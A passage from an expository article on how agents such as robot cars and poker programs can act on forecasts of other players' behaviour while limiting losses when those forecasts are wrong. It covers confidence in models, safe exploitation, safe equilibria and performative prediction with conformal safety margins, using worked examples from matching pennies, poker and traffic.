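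Nakamura and Bansal tested this on two recorded traffic scenes, with a simulated robot car approaching an intersection at 21 metres per second. In one, a human driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane. With the original forecasts, the robot car detected the danger only 10 metres before the stop line and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. With the confidence estimate, it detected the danger 52 metres before the line and stopped in time. In the other scene, a driver runs a stop sign, and the robot car again crashed only without the confidence estimate. They chose rare manoeuvres that the network was likely to predict badly and tuned the minimum β by hand to work in both scenes, so the benefit in ordinary traffic could be much smaller.

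Speed has been another obstacle because the robot must combine every β with every goal and every possible movement, then repeat this for each future step. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with 8,192 random samples. Each sample draws a β and a goal from the current beliefs and simulates one possible walk. A graphics processor runs all the samples in parallel and forecasts ten steps in 0.008 seconds, which is 300 times as fast as a plain Python version of the same method on an ordinary processor and about 30 times as fast as a compiled version.

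Lu and colleagues used the method on a real robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts for several people covered most of the free space. They fixed this by ruling out fast movement for anyone standing still. They attribute some near-misses to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

### Random behaviour and unknown goals

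A low β means the model is predicting badly, but it doesn't identify the cause. The opponent may be erratic, or he may have a goal that the model omits. In the two-action example, the update depends only on how often he takes the better action. Suppose the matcher's model gives Heads a value of 1 and Tails a value of 0, and the opponent plays each 10 times in 20 rounds. The probability of β = 2 falls from 50% to about 0.02%, whether he tossed a coin or strictly alternated between Heads and Tails. Her forecast is then 50% in either case, although the alternating opponent is fully predictable.

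The people who returned to their starting point in Fisac and colleagues' experiment were like the alternating opponent. They had a definite destination, but the robot's model could explain their movements only as a lack of rationality. Keeping more distance is a reasonable first response whether someone is wandering or walking to a destination the model doesn't include. After that, the robot should leave room on all sides of a person who is wandering, but if she is walking to an unlisted door, it should work out where she is going and pass behind her.

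Treating purposeful movement as random can be dangerous. When β is near 0, the model draws each future step almost independently, so steps in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Ten one-metre steps in random directions leave a person about three metres from where she began, but ten steps towards a door take her ten metres. The forecast therefore gives almost no probability to where she will actually be. Frequent replanning reduces the danger because the robot can correct its forecast as she approaches. Tian and colleagues' monitor avoids the problem by guarding against anything the other driver could physically do when its confidence is low.

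The distinction also matters when a robot is learning what someone wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of possible objectives doesn't include distance from the table, so it infers a low β for every objective on the list. The paper interprets this as a sign that the list is incomplete, but a clumsy or accidental push could have the same effect. The robot should ignore an accident, but it should ask about a deliberate push or learn a new objective from it.

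The robot can also make the opposite mistake. Bobu and colleagues point out that an objective on its list may explain a push fairly well even though the person wants something that isn't on the list. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight noise in the person's movements. A longer list makes this more likely because any single push has more possible explanations. They see much more human input as the only solution, since a wrong objective may fit each push separately but no wrong objective will keep fitting all of them as pushes accumulate.

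A pattern in the surprises can help separate the two cases. Accidental pushes should vary in direction, while someone who wants the cup near the table will keep pushing down. Betting on such a pattern, as in the previous section's tests, would provide evidence that a single β discards.

### A separate confidence for each depth of reasoning

An agent with several models of its opponent can track how well each one predicts. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulates players who do this with recursive models. It calls the ability to reason about another's beliefs and aims *theory of mind* and counts its depth in orders.

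In rock-paper-scissors, a zero-order player looks only at his opponent's past moves. If she has mostly played paper, he expects paper and plays scissors. A first-order player considers what she expects of him. If he has mostly played paper himself, he thinks she will play scissors, so he plays rock. A second-order player imagines a first-order opponent. If she has mostly played paper, he thinks she expects him to answer with scissors and will therefore play rock, so he plays paper.

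A higher-order player also makes the lower-order predictions and has to combine them. He gives each order from the first upwards a confidence c between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the zero-order forecast is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, while first-order reasoning predicts paper with c = 0.9. The player multiplies the zero-order probabilities by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to paper. His combined forecast is 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors, so he plays scissors.

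After each round, the confidence changes as follows:

- after a wrong prediction, c becomes (1 − λ)c
- after a correct prediction, c becomes (1 − λ)c + λ

Here λ is the *learning speed*, also between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and drops to 0.36 after a wrong one. For the second order of theory of mind and above, confidence doesn't change after a correct prediction if a lower order made the same prediction, so the player gains confidence in deeper reasoning only when he needs it.

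The confidence c is a running average of successes that gives more weight to recent rounds, not the probability that the model is right. A first-order model that guesses at random in rock-paper-scissors will be correct a third of the time, so its confidence will stay near one third instead of falling to zero.

De Weerd and colleagues ran matches of 20 rounds for a wide range of learning speeds, with 500 matches for each combination. First-order players mostly beat zero-order players, and second-order players mostly beat first-order ones. Third-order players had only a small advantage over second-order players. A fourth order brought no further advantage, and the player with the higher learning speed tended to win. Players also gained little from going beyond the second order in two games with five actions and in a bidding game.

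The confidence updates explain this limit. When a third-order player meets a second-order player, both start with zero-order play. Their first-order predictions succeed, so both move up to first-order play. Their second-order predictions then succeed, and they move up again. Now none of the second-order player's models fits her opponent, so she loses confidence in all of them and returns to zero-order play. When the third-order player adjusts to exploit this, she recognises what he is doing and moves back up. Her constant changes make her hard for him to predict.

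In a cooperative task, reasoning at the right depth matters more than reasoning deeply. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose between two options and rewarded them only when their choices differed. When each agent could see only its partner's previous choice, pairs whose theory-of-mind orders were exactly one apart earned the maximum of 75 points. Pairs of equal order, or two orders apart, earned nothing, so two second-order agents did no better than two zero-order agents.

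Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It counts each order's wrong predictions and either follows the order with the fewest errors or picks one at random, where each error divides an order's weight by e (about 2.7). They report that this agent coordinated well with different types of partner.

### Forgetting and delay

A long record of success makes any such estimate slow to respond when the opponent changes. Suppose the matcher begins with even odds on β = 0 and β = 2, and her opponent chooses the action the model rates as better for 50 rounds. If he then does the opposite in every round, it takes 20 rounds for the probability of β = 2 to fall below 50%. Mu and colleagues' error counts have the same problem. If only one order predicts the partner correctly for 50 rounds and then only another does, the second can take up to 50 rounds to catch up.

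The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade. Fisac and colleagues move the beliefs about β slightly towards equality between observations. Nakamura and Bansal use the rule

belief before the next action = (1 − ε) · current belief + ε · initial belief

where ε is a small number that sets the rate of forgetting. With ε = 0.05, the matcher's probability for β = 2 levels off at about 97%, however long the opponent follows the model. After he switches, two surprises are enough to push it below 50%.

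Faster forgetting also causes more false alarms. An opponent who follows β = 2 takes the worse action 12% of the time, so he will first do it twice in a row after about 79 rounds on average. The matcher then loses confidence in a correct model. De Weerd and colleagues' learning speed, λ, involves the same tradeoff. Starting from full confidence, c falls below one half after one wrong prediction if λ is 0.6, but only after seven if λ is 0.1. In their simulations, a high learning speed also made zero-order players easy to exploit, because they reacted strongly and predictably to the latest round.

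Confidence may fall and recover at very different speeds. During the U-turn in Nakamura and Bansal's tests, confidence dropped sharply as soon as the driver began to turn, then recovered as the network's forecasts improved. Raising the minimum β delayed the recovery but not the drop. A higher minimum makes the low-confidence curve more like the original, so each correct forecast provides less evidence for choosing between the two.

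An agent can sometimes anticipate a change in behaviour. Lu and colleagues' robot resets its beliefs about a person when she leaves a goal, since she is probably about to head somewhere new. Without such a cue, the agent's confidence in its model can't fall until the opponent has done something unexpected. The recordings that Nakamura and Bansal used contain one observation every half second, and a car travelling at 21 metres per second covers more than 10 metres in that time. An opponent who understands the delay can behave predictably while little is at stake, then switch in a round where a wrong forecast would do serious harm.

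## Limiting losses when the model may be wrong

### How much confidence a bet on the model needs

An agent can use its model confidence to decide how far to depart from a safe strategy. Suppose the matcher's model says that her opponent plays Heads 70% of the time. If she plays Heads with probability 0.5 + x instead of one half, she gains 0.8x per round when the model is right. If the model is wrong, the worst case is an opponent who always plays Tails, and she then loses 2x per round. Let c be the probability that the model is right. Leaning towards Heads pays on average when

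c · 0.8x > (1 − c) · 2x

which requires c to be above 5/7, or about 71%. The size of x makes no difference to this threshold. For any forecast q above one half, the break-even confidence is 1/(2q), which is 56% for a forecast of 90% and 98% for a forecast of 51%.

Ganzfried and Sun (2016) show in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a slightly wrong opponent model leads to only small losses. If every probability in the model is within δ of the truth, the payoff of any strategy differs from the predicted payoff by at most MNδ, where N is the number of actions and M is the largest possible gain or loss. In matching pennies, N is 2 and M is 1, so an error of 0.05 changes the payoff by at most 0.10. If the model predicts that the opponent plays Heads 70% of the time but the true rate is 65%, always playing Heads earns 0.30 per round instead of 0.40.

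An agent that can't estimate c can limit its possible loss instead. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced *ε-safe* strategies, whose exploitability is at most ε. The agent plays the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its model. With ε = 0.1, the matcher plays Heads 55% of the time. She gains 0.04 per round if the model is right and loses at most 0.10 if it is wrong.

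### Feigned weakness

Sometimes the opponent produces the misleading evidence on purpose. For example, he might play 35 Heads in 50 rounds while the matcher tosses a coin and keeps count. He loses nothing on average by doing this, since every strategy has an expected payoff of zero against a coin toss. When she starts playing Heads every round, he switches to Tails. His overall frequency of Heads takes 20 rounds to fall to one half, and she loses a unit in each of them.

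A player who adjusts to an opponent's past play can be exploited when the opponent changes strategy. Game theorists call this the "get taught and exploited" problem. Ganzfried and Sun describe a poker player who starts off extremely conservatively, then becomes aggressive once he suspects that his opponent is adjusting. They add that he may not have planned this, since a run of bad cards can make anyone look cautious, and a player who notices that he has this image may decide to take advantage of it.

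The trick is less profitable if the opponent has to lose units setting it up. If the matcher had played Heads from the beginning, she would have won 35 of the first 50 rounds and lost 15, for a profit of 20 units. The later losses would only have brought her back to zero.

### Pinning the opponent to the model

Finding the best ε-safe strategy is easy in matching pennies, but in 2004 it was impractical for games of even moderate size. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presented a way to do it for poker. The paper imagines an agent that has a model of an earlier version of a poker program and suspects that its designer has since changed it. The new version might play 75% of hands as before and the other 25% in some unknown way.

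To prepare for the possibility that the model is wrong, the agent solves a modified game. Before each hand, a hidden chance event forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise he is free to play as well as he can. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the modified game is the *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

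In matching pennies with the 70% model, the forced rounds contribute 0.7p to the overall probability of Heads. When p is below 5/7, this is less than one half, so the opponent can use his free rounds to bring the total to exactly one half. The matcher tosses a coin because he would punish any bias in her play. When p is above 5/7, Heads is more likely than Tails even if he plays Tails in every free round, so she always plays Heads. Her response therefore changes at exactly the break-even confidence of 5/7. Poker involves many decisions with different break-even points, so the response to a poker model changes more gradually as p rises.

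Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. If the response's exploitability is ε, it earns ε less than the value of the game in the free hands, because the opponent does it as much harm as possible there. Any alternative with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least as much in those hands. If it also earned more in the forced hands, it would be a better reply to the same opponent, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is by definition the best reply. The theorem doesn't give the exploitability that a given p will produce, so the user has to try several values of p.

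They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, using a simplified version of the game to compute the strategies. One of the opponents was A60, a failed experimental program with severe weaknesses. The results are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750:

| Strategy | Result against A60 | Worst result against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −701 |
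| Restricted Nash response to the same model | +582 | −45 |
| Approximate equilibrium | +93 | 0 |

Johanson and colleagues chose p so that the restricted Nash response's exploitability would be close to 100. This response won far less from A60 than the best response did, but still six times as much as the equilibrium strategy. They also built two adaptive players, each choosing among four counter-strategies during a match, and tested them against two programs they had not modelled. The player that used restricted Nash responses won more than the equilibrium strategy, while the one that used best responses did poorly.

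### Setting confidence by the number of observations

Using a single p treats every part of the model as equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that this works badly when the model comes from limited data. In situations they had never observed, their model predicted by default that the opponent would call, and a high p made the response rely on this guess. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable. Even with a million games, high values of p improved results against the model but worsened them against the real opponent. Records of the opponent playing against itself were useless because they covered too little of the game.

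Their *data biased response* gives each decision point its own p. One of their rules is

p = P · n / (n + s)

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act at that point, P is the maximum confidence and s controls how quickly confidence grows. At a point the agent has never observed, p is 0, so the agent prepares for the worst there. With P = 1 and s = 1, p is 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine.

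When P is 1, this rule has an exact Bayesian meaning, in which the agent's prior beliefs carry as much weight as s extra observations chosen by an adversary. Johanson and Bowling prove that the data biased response maximizes the agent's worst-case expected payoff over the adversary's choices. After 35 Heads in 50 rounds, with s = 1, the adversary can only move the matcher's forecast of Heads between 35/51 and 36/51, or about 69% to 71%.

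She therefore plays Heads every round, which has an exploitability of 1. The rule protects her from drawing conclusions from small samples, but not from an opponent who has feigned a weakness for 50 rounds. To protect herself from such an opponent, she would have to set P below about 73%, which would keep her at the equilibrium strategy.

In Johanson and Bowling's experiments, a rule that reached maximum confidence after ten observations worked with anything from 100 to a million games and made some use of the self-play records. A rule that reached maximum confidence after a single observation still fitted the model too closely and did worse against the real opponent.

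### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Another approach links the permitted loss to the agent's earlier gains. Ganzfried and Sandholm developed it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), after an earlier conjecture that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how the agent keeps a running total, k, of the *gifts* it has received through the opponent's mistakes.

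In the most direct version, the agent plays the best ε-safe response to its model with ε = k. After each round, it calculates its strategy's average payoff against what the opponent did, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to k. Averaging over its own random choices keeps the agent from mistaking luck for the opponent's mistakes. A bad round can reduce k by at most the strategy's exploitability, which never exceeds k, so k cannot become negative. Over any number of rounds, the agent's expected winnings are at least what an equilibrium strategy would guarantee, even if the opponent feigns a weakness, because the agent can only lose what the opponent has already given away.

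Matching pennies has no gifts, because an equilibrium player earns exactly zero whatever the opponent does. So k stays at 0 and the matcher can never deviate. Suppose the opponent had a third option, standing his coin on its edge, that always lost him one unit. If he did this once, k would rise to 1. The matcher could then play Heads for certain in one round, or with probability 55% for ten rounds, even if the opponent played Tails every time.

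A player willing to accept a fixed total loss can do better in games without gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) studies algorithms that learn to do almost as well as the best fixed strategy while keeping their total expected loss relative to a chosen safe strategy below a constant, however long the game lasts. Such algorithms already existed for agents that learn what every action would have earned. The paper extends the result to agents that see only their own payoffs, provided the safe strategy gives every action some probability, as the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies does. A matcher could therefore limit her total expected loss and still profit indefinitely from an opponent who kept playing 70% Heads.

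### Checking a strategy before playing it

In July 2026, Li and Huang combined restricted responses with continuous statistical testing in a method called budget-constrained confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR). The agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and a budget that caps its exploitability. Li and Huang tested the method mainly in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

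The agent sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups of similar situations and tracks 30 action frequencies. For each frequency, it computes a *confidence sequence*, a running interval that, like the betting tests described earlier, remains valid however often it is checked. It counts a frequency as a weakness only when the whole interval is more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions about the data, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%.

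The agent then builds a conservative opponent model using the end of each interval closest to equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time in some group of situations, and the interval for this opponent runs from 45% to 75%. The model adds 25 percentage points to the equilibrium probability of raising, even though the best single estimate of the difference might be 40 points. Where the agent hasn't confirmed a weakness, the model assumes equilibrium play.

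Next, the agent computes a restricted response to this model, constraining the opponent at each decision point as in a data biased response. It chooses p from seven levels between 0 and 0.9. Before playing the resulting strategy, it calculates the strategy's exploitability in the original game. If this exceeds the budget, the agent discards the strategy and tries a lower p. Otherwise, it tests up to two higher levels. It then plays the accepted strategy unchanged until the next checkpoint. An 800-hand match has six checkpoints, the first after 40 hands.

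This search needs responses between full equilibrium and full exploitation. In matching pennies, restricted responses jump from an exploitability of 0 to 1, so CS-RNR would always play the equilibrium. Leduc has many intermediate responses. Against one opponent who called too often, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

Li and Huang ran 800-hand matches against 24 artificial opponents, half of them with one or two glaring mistakes and half with slight biases throughout their play. They compared CS-RNR with several alternatives. One was an all-or-nothing gate, which tries out a possible exploit in 10% of hands and switches to a full best response only after winning enough money from it. Another was a simple mixture that plays a best response to the model in half the hands and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. The gains are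 averages in chips per hand over the last fifth of each match:

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 0.034 | not certified |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. The gate lost money to three opponents because it kept losing money on inconclusive trials. The simple mixture gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the budget. Even a model close to equilibrium can have an extreme best response, just as a 51% forecast of Heads leads the matcher to play Heads every time, and playing such a response in half the hands removes only half the danger.

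A fixed p of 0.5 gained almost as much as CS-RNR and also stayed within the budget, although nothing in the method ensured that it would. In another test on six of the opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 had an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget. Checking each strategy saves the user from guessing which p will be safe.

In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on hidden dice, CS-RNR gained 0.181 per hand, 5.8 times as much as the gate. Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands of Liar's Dice, Leduc and a larger version of Leduc, played against opponents who changed strategy during the match. The expected loss never exceeded the certified limit by more than the allowed numerical error of 0.005 chips. One opponent in Leduc feigned a weakness and then best-responded to the agent's attempt to exploit it. Against this opponent, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared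 with 1.25 for the same system without a budget.

### Does safety depend on the opponent model?

Li and Huang argue that a mistaken opponent model can reduce CS-RNR's gains but can't make it unsafe. This guarantee holds because the agent calculates the worst-case loss without using the opponent model, so the limit applies to every opponent, including one who knows the agent's strategy. The guarantee needs a small correction when the agent knows the value of the game only approximately.

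The separation is older than their method, however. An ε-safe strategy loses at most ε whether the model behind it is good or bad. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, states the general theorem that if every available strategy respects a loss limit, the agent can choose among them with any model or data and still respect it. Li and Huang's claim that earlier guarantees weaken when the opponent model is wrong holds for methods that fix p in advance, since the exploitability produced by a given p changes with the model, but not for ε-safe strategies. CS-RNR adds a practical way to enforce the limit as the model changes.

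The budget also permits repeated losses. At 0.15 chips per hand, an agent could lose 120 chips over 800 hands, and CS-RNR does not drop a strategy just because it is losing. In matches of 5,000 hands, it lost about 0.002 chips per hand to two of the opponents. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method would stop deviating once the gifts ran out. Under either method, the agent must also know the game's exact rules and payoffs to calculate the worst case.

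Calculating exactly how exploitable a strategy is is feasible only in small games. In Leduc, which has 288 distinct decision situations, this calculation takes about three milliseconds, while computing the strategy takes almost seven seconds. Limit Texas hold'em has about 10^18 game states. For the larger no-limit version, Jeary and Turrini note that players must rely on simplified games even to compute an equilibrium. A strict guarantee may then be impossible because the starting strategy is itself exploitable. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, *adaptation safety*, which requires only that trying to exploit an opponent does not make the agent more exploitable.

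### Too little evidence

Safe methods often fail to find anything to exploit. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a rise in an action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes around 1,000 observations of the relevant situations. An 800-hand match produced 40 to 155 per group. In longer matches against the 12 opponents with slight biases, CS-RNR found something to exploit in one opponent within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

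A large weakness can also go undetected if it rarely comes up. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made serious mistakes in an uncommon situation. A player who knew about these mistakes could have won at least 1.30 chips per hand, but CS-RNR won nothing in 800 hands because the situation did not come up often enough.

Playing more hands may not help when the relevant evidence is hidden under the rules of the game. Suppose an opponent in poker faces a final bet and can only fold or call. His cards are revealed only if he calls, so the hands in which the agent sees his cards include no folds. An estimate based on these hands would be that he never folds, whatever cards he holds. Guo proves that more data of this kind make such an estimate more precise but do not correct it.

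In Guo's solution, the agent deliberately takes hands to showdown, using only strategies within its loss limit, and infers the folds by subtraction. If the opponent faces the bet with a weak card in 50% of all hands and calls with a weak card in 20%, he must fold it in the other 30%. All else being equal, the agent needs twice as many hands to study a situation that safe play can bring about half as often, and four times as many to halve the error. In simulations with a million hands, these probes raised the gain the agent could certify against one opponent who folded too often from 0.485 to 0.692. The method assumes that the opponent keeps the same strategy while the agent studies him.

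### Games without a safe equilibrium strategy

All these methods can fall back on an equilibrium strategy because, in a two-player zero-sum game, it guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. Most interactions are not zero-sum, and in those this guarantee may not hold. In Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 90% and has an expected payoff of −0.1. A driver who follows this strategy against someone who always goes straight has an expected payoff of −1.9.

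Always swerving is the *maximin* strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff, and it never yields less than −1. But if he reliably swerves, she would get 1 unit more by going straight. If they both go straight, she gets 9 units less than if she had swerved, so she should go straight only if she is at least 90% sure that he will swerve.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise between the Nash equilibrium and maximin strategies. The agent assumes that her opponent tries to minimise her payoff with probability ε and otherwise best-responds in his own interest. In a *safe equilibrium*, she best-responds to this mixture, and his self-interested strategy is a best response to hers. In Chicken, she swerves 90% of the time if ε is below 0.1 and always swerves if it is above. Her strategy can differ from both the Nash equilibrium and maximin strategies, as it does in a game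 about defending three targets when ε is between about 0.31 and 0.57.

Besides hostility, an agent may choose a positive ε because the other player may value the outcomes differently than the agent thinks, or follow another equilibrium. An agent with an opponent model can replace the hostile part with the model's predictions, which extends the restricted Nash response to games that are not zero-sum.

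Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known. His exact algorithm took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each and almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

A safe equilibrium also does not limit the agent's losses. With ε = 0.05, the driver goes straight 10% of the time, so her expected payoff against someone who never swerves is still −1.9. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, describe a method that takes as inputs the agent's confidence in a prediction and the loss it will tolerate. If the driver accepts an expected payoff up to 0.9 below the maximin guarantee of −1, she can go straight at most 10% of the time, however confident she is that the other driver will swerve. If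 she tolerates no extra loss, she must always swerve, and a driver who learns this will go straight every time.

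## When acting on a forecast changes the behaviour it forecasts

An opponent in Chicken goes straight because it benefits from doing so, but people also change their behaviour around an agent without trying to take advantage of it. A pedestrian may step aside when a self-driving car is about to pass close to her, but keep walking straight ahead if it leaves her plenty of room. Suppose engineers build an accurate opponent model from a thousand recorded encounters with a car that passes close to pedestrians. If they then program the car to keep its distance, pedestrians will step aside less often, and the model will be wrong even though nobody has tried to mislead the engineers.

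*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses the term *endogenous distribution shift* for a change in other agents' behaviour that results from the predicting agent's own change of policy. The model's good record comes entirely from encounters under the old policy, so it is weak evidence that the model will predict well under the new one, and another thousand encounters under the old policy wouldn't make it stronger.

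### Response functions and self-consistent forecasts

Let p be the car's forecast probability that the pedestrian will step aside, and let r(p) be the true probability that she does so when the car acts on that forecast. The function r is the *response function*. A forecast is *self-consistent* if p = r(p), meaning it stays correct when the car acts on it.

Suppose the car leaves more room when it thinks the pedestrian is likely to change course, and that

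r(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

With a forecast of 0, the car passes close to her and she steps aside 80% of the time. With a forecast of 1, the car leaves her plenty of room and she steps aside 30% of the time. The self-consistent forecast is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53.

The engineers don't know r, but they can recalibrate repeatedly. They drive for a while, record how often pedestrians step aside, and use that frequency as the next forecast. If their first forecast is 0, and each batch of data is large enough that chance has little effect, the next forecasts are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, settling at about 0.53. Each error is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction.

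Now suppose that pedestrians are more sensitive to the car's distance, so that r(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, kept between 0 and 1. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5. If the engineers start close to it, at 0.52, the next forecasts are 0.47, 0.55, 0.43, 0.60, 0.35, 0.73, 0.16 and 1. From then on, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1. All pedestrians step aside when it is 0 and none do when it is 1, so each forecast is completely wrong even though it matches the latest data exactly.

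What separates the two cases is the *contraction condition*:

|r(p) − r(q)| ≤ L · |p − q| for all forecasts p and q, with L below 1

For a straight line, L is the steepness, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. When the condition holds, exactly one forecast is self-consistent, and repeated recalibration converges to it from any starting point.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) proves a similar result for machine-learning models with many parameters. Retraining on the latest data converges if

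ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is the L of the contraction condition.

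A self-consistent forecast can exist even when recalibration fails to find it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts could not be accurate, because publishing them would change the activity they described. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, by showing that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever r is continuous. The graph of r begins at or above 0 when p = 0 and ends at or below 1 when p = 1, so it must meet the line r(p) = p.

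Smaller steps can reach a self-consistent forecast that full recalibration overshoots. In the second example, if the engineers move only halfway from each forecast to the observed frequency, they go from 0.52 to 0.495 and then to 0.501. Any step smaller than 80% converges in this example. Smaller steps don't help if r has a jump that leaves no single forecast self-consistent. This would happen if pedestrians stepped aside exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can still pass a chosen set of calibration tests to any desired accuracy, and that a learner can find them efficiently from observed outcomes. Randomisation is also the main defence against opponents who try to falsify forecasts.

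### Conformal prediction and where interaction breaks it

A car planning its path must allow for how far a pedestrian might stray from her predicted position. *Conformal prediction* uses a predictor's past errors to set this safety margin. Suppose an engineer runs the car 19 times and records the largest distance in each run between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. The engineer uses the 18th smallest of these errors, say 1.2 metres, as a radius around each predicted position. The pedestrian then has at least a 90% chance of staying within that radius throughout the next run. In general, with K runs and a permitted failure rate of ε, the radius is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

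The method works even with a bad predictor, which just produces a larger radius. But it requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 20 errors, including the new one, is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest.

Pedestrians can react to the car without violating exchangeability, provided the car follows the same policy in all 20 runs, because the recorded errors then already reflect their reactions. Exchangeability fails when the car starts using the new 1.2-metre radius as a margin, because it planned the first 19 runs without that margin and plans the 20th with it. Nineteen more runs with the margin would give a different radius, which would change the car's plan again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe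 Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit solve this by repeating the cycle until the radii stop changing. Their vehicle begins with no margin. In each round, they run it 250 times, compute new conformal radii for up to ten time steps ahead, and adjust the old radii most of the way towards the new ones. This partial step is the same kind of smoothing that steadied the second response function.

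Their convergence theorem assumes that

L_MPC · L_CP < 1

L_MPC limits how much everyone's movements change for a given change in the radius, and L_CP limits how much the conformal radius changes for a given change in those movements. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, so the condition mainly requires that the vehicles don't react too strongly. The safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, where using the radius produces the behaviour it was calculated from.

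They tested the method in simulations in which vehicles cross a circular area and avoid one another. With two vehicles, only one used conformal margins, and at most 15% of the other's positions were supposed to fall outside the predicted region. With three, all of them used margins and the limit was 10%. Each cell below gives the result for two vehicles, then for three:

| Method | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the region | Successful runs |
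|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% / 35.2% | – | 57.0% / 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% / 2.3% | 0.3% / 40.4% | 90.5% / 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% / 1.0% | 12.4% / 11.0% | 96.5% / 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained | 1.5% / 0.0% | 4.1% / 7.1% | 97.0% / 97.0% |

Calibrating only once made the margin far too wide with two vehicles, and some runs failed because the vehicles blocked each other. With three vehicles, the margin was much too narrow. A designer therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions is at least cautious.

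With two vehicles, the first vehicle's average deviation from its intended path was 0.59 after one round, then 0.30, 0.36 and 0.32, so the swings shrank as they did with the first response function. With three vehicles and no retraining, the radii almost settled around the fourth round, but the swings grew again when Binny and Dixit kept going. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable in this case. While the vehicles were learning, 42.5% of the initial runs in the two-vehicle test ended in a collision, as did 6.5% of the runs after the second recalibration. Collisions don't matter in a simulator, but they rule out learning this way on a real street.

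### A guarantee for every update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim to keep the car safe while it learns. The car starts with a radius that its designers already know to be safe, which may be very large. After each batch of runs, it calculates the conformal radius q for its current policy, then adds an allowance for how differently people might behave under the next one:

new radius ≥ q + β · (change in the car's controls)

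The constant β limits how far the other agents' paths can move when the car's controls change by one unit. Because the new controls depend on the new radius, the car has to solve for both together. It can do this numerically, or it can use a second constant that limits how much the controls change for each unit of radius. Multiplying the two constants gives a single reaction strength, κ, and the condition becomes

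new radius ≥ q + κ · |new radius − old radius|

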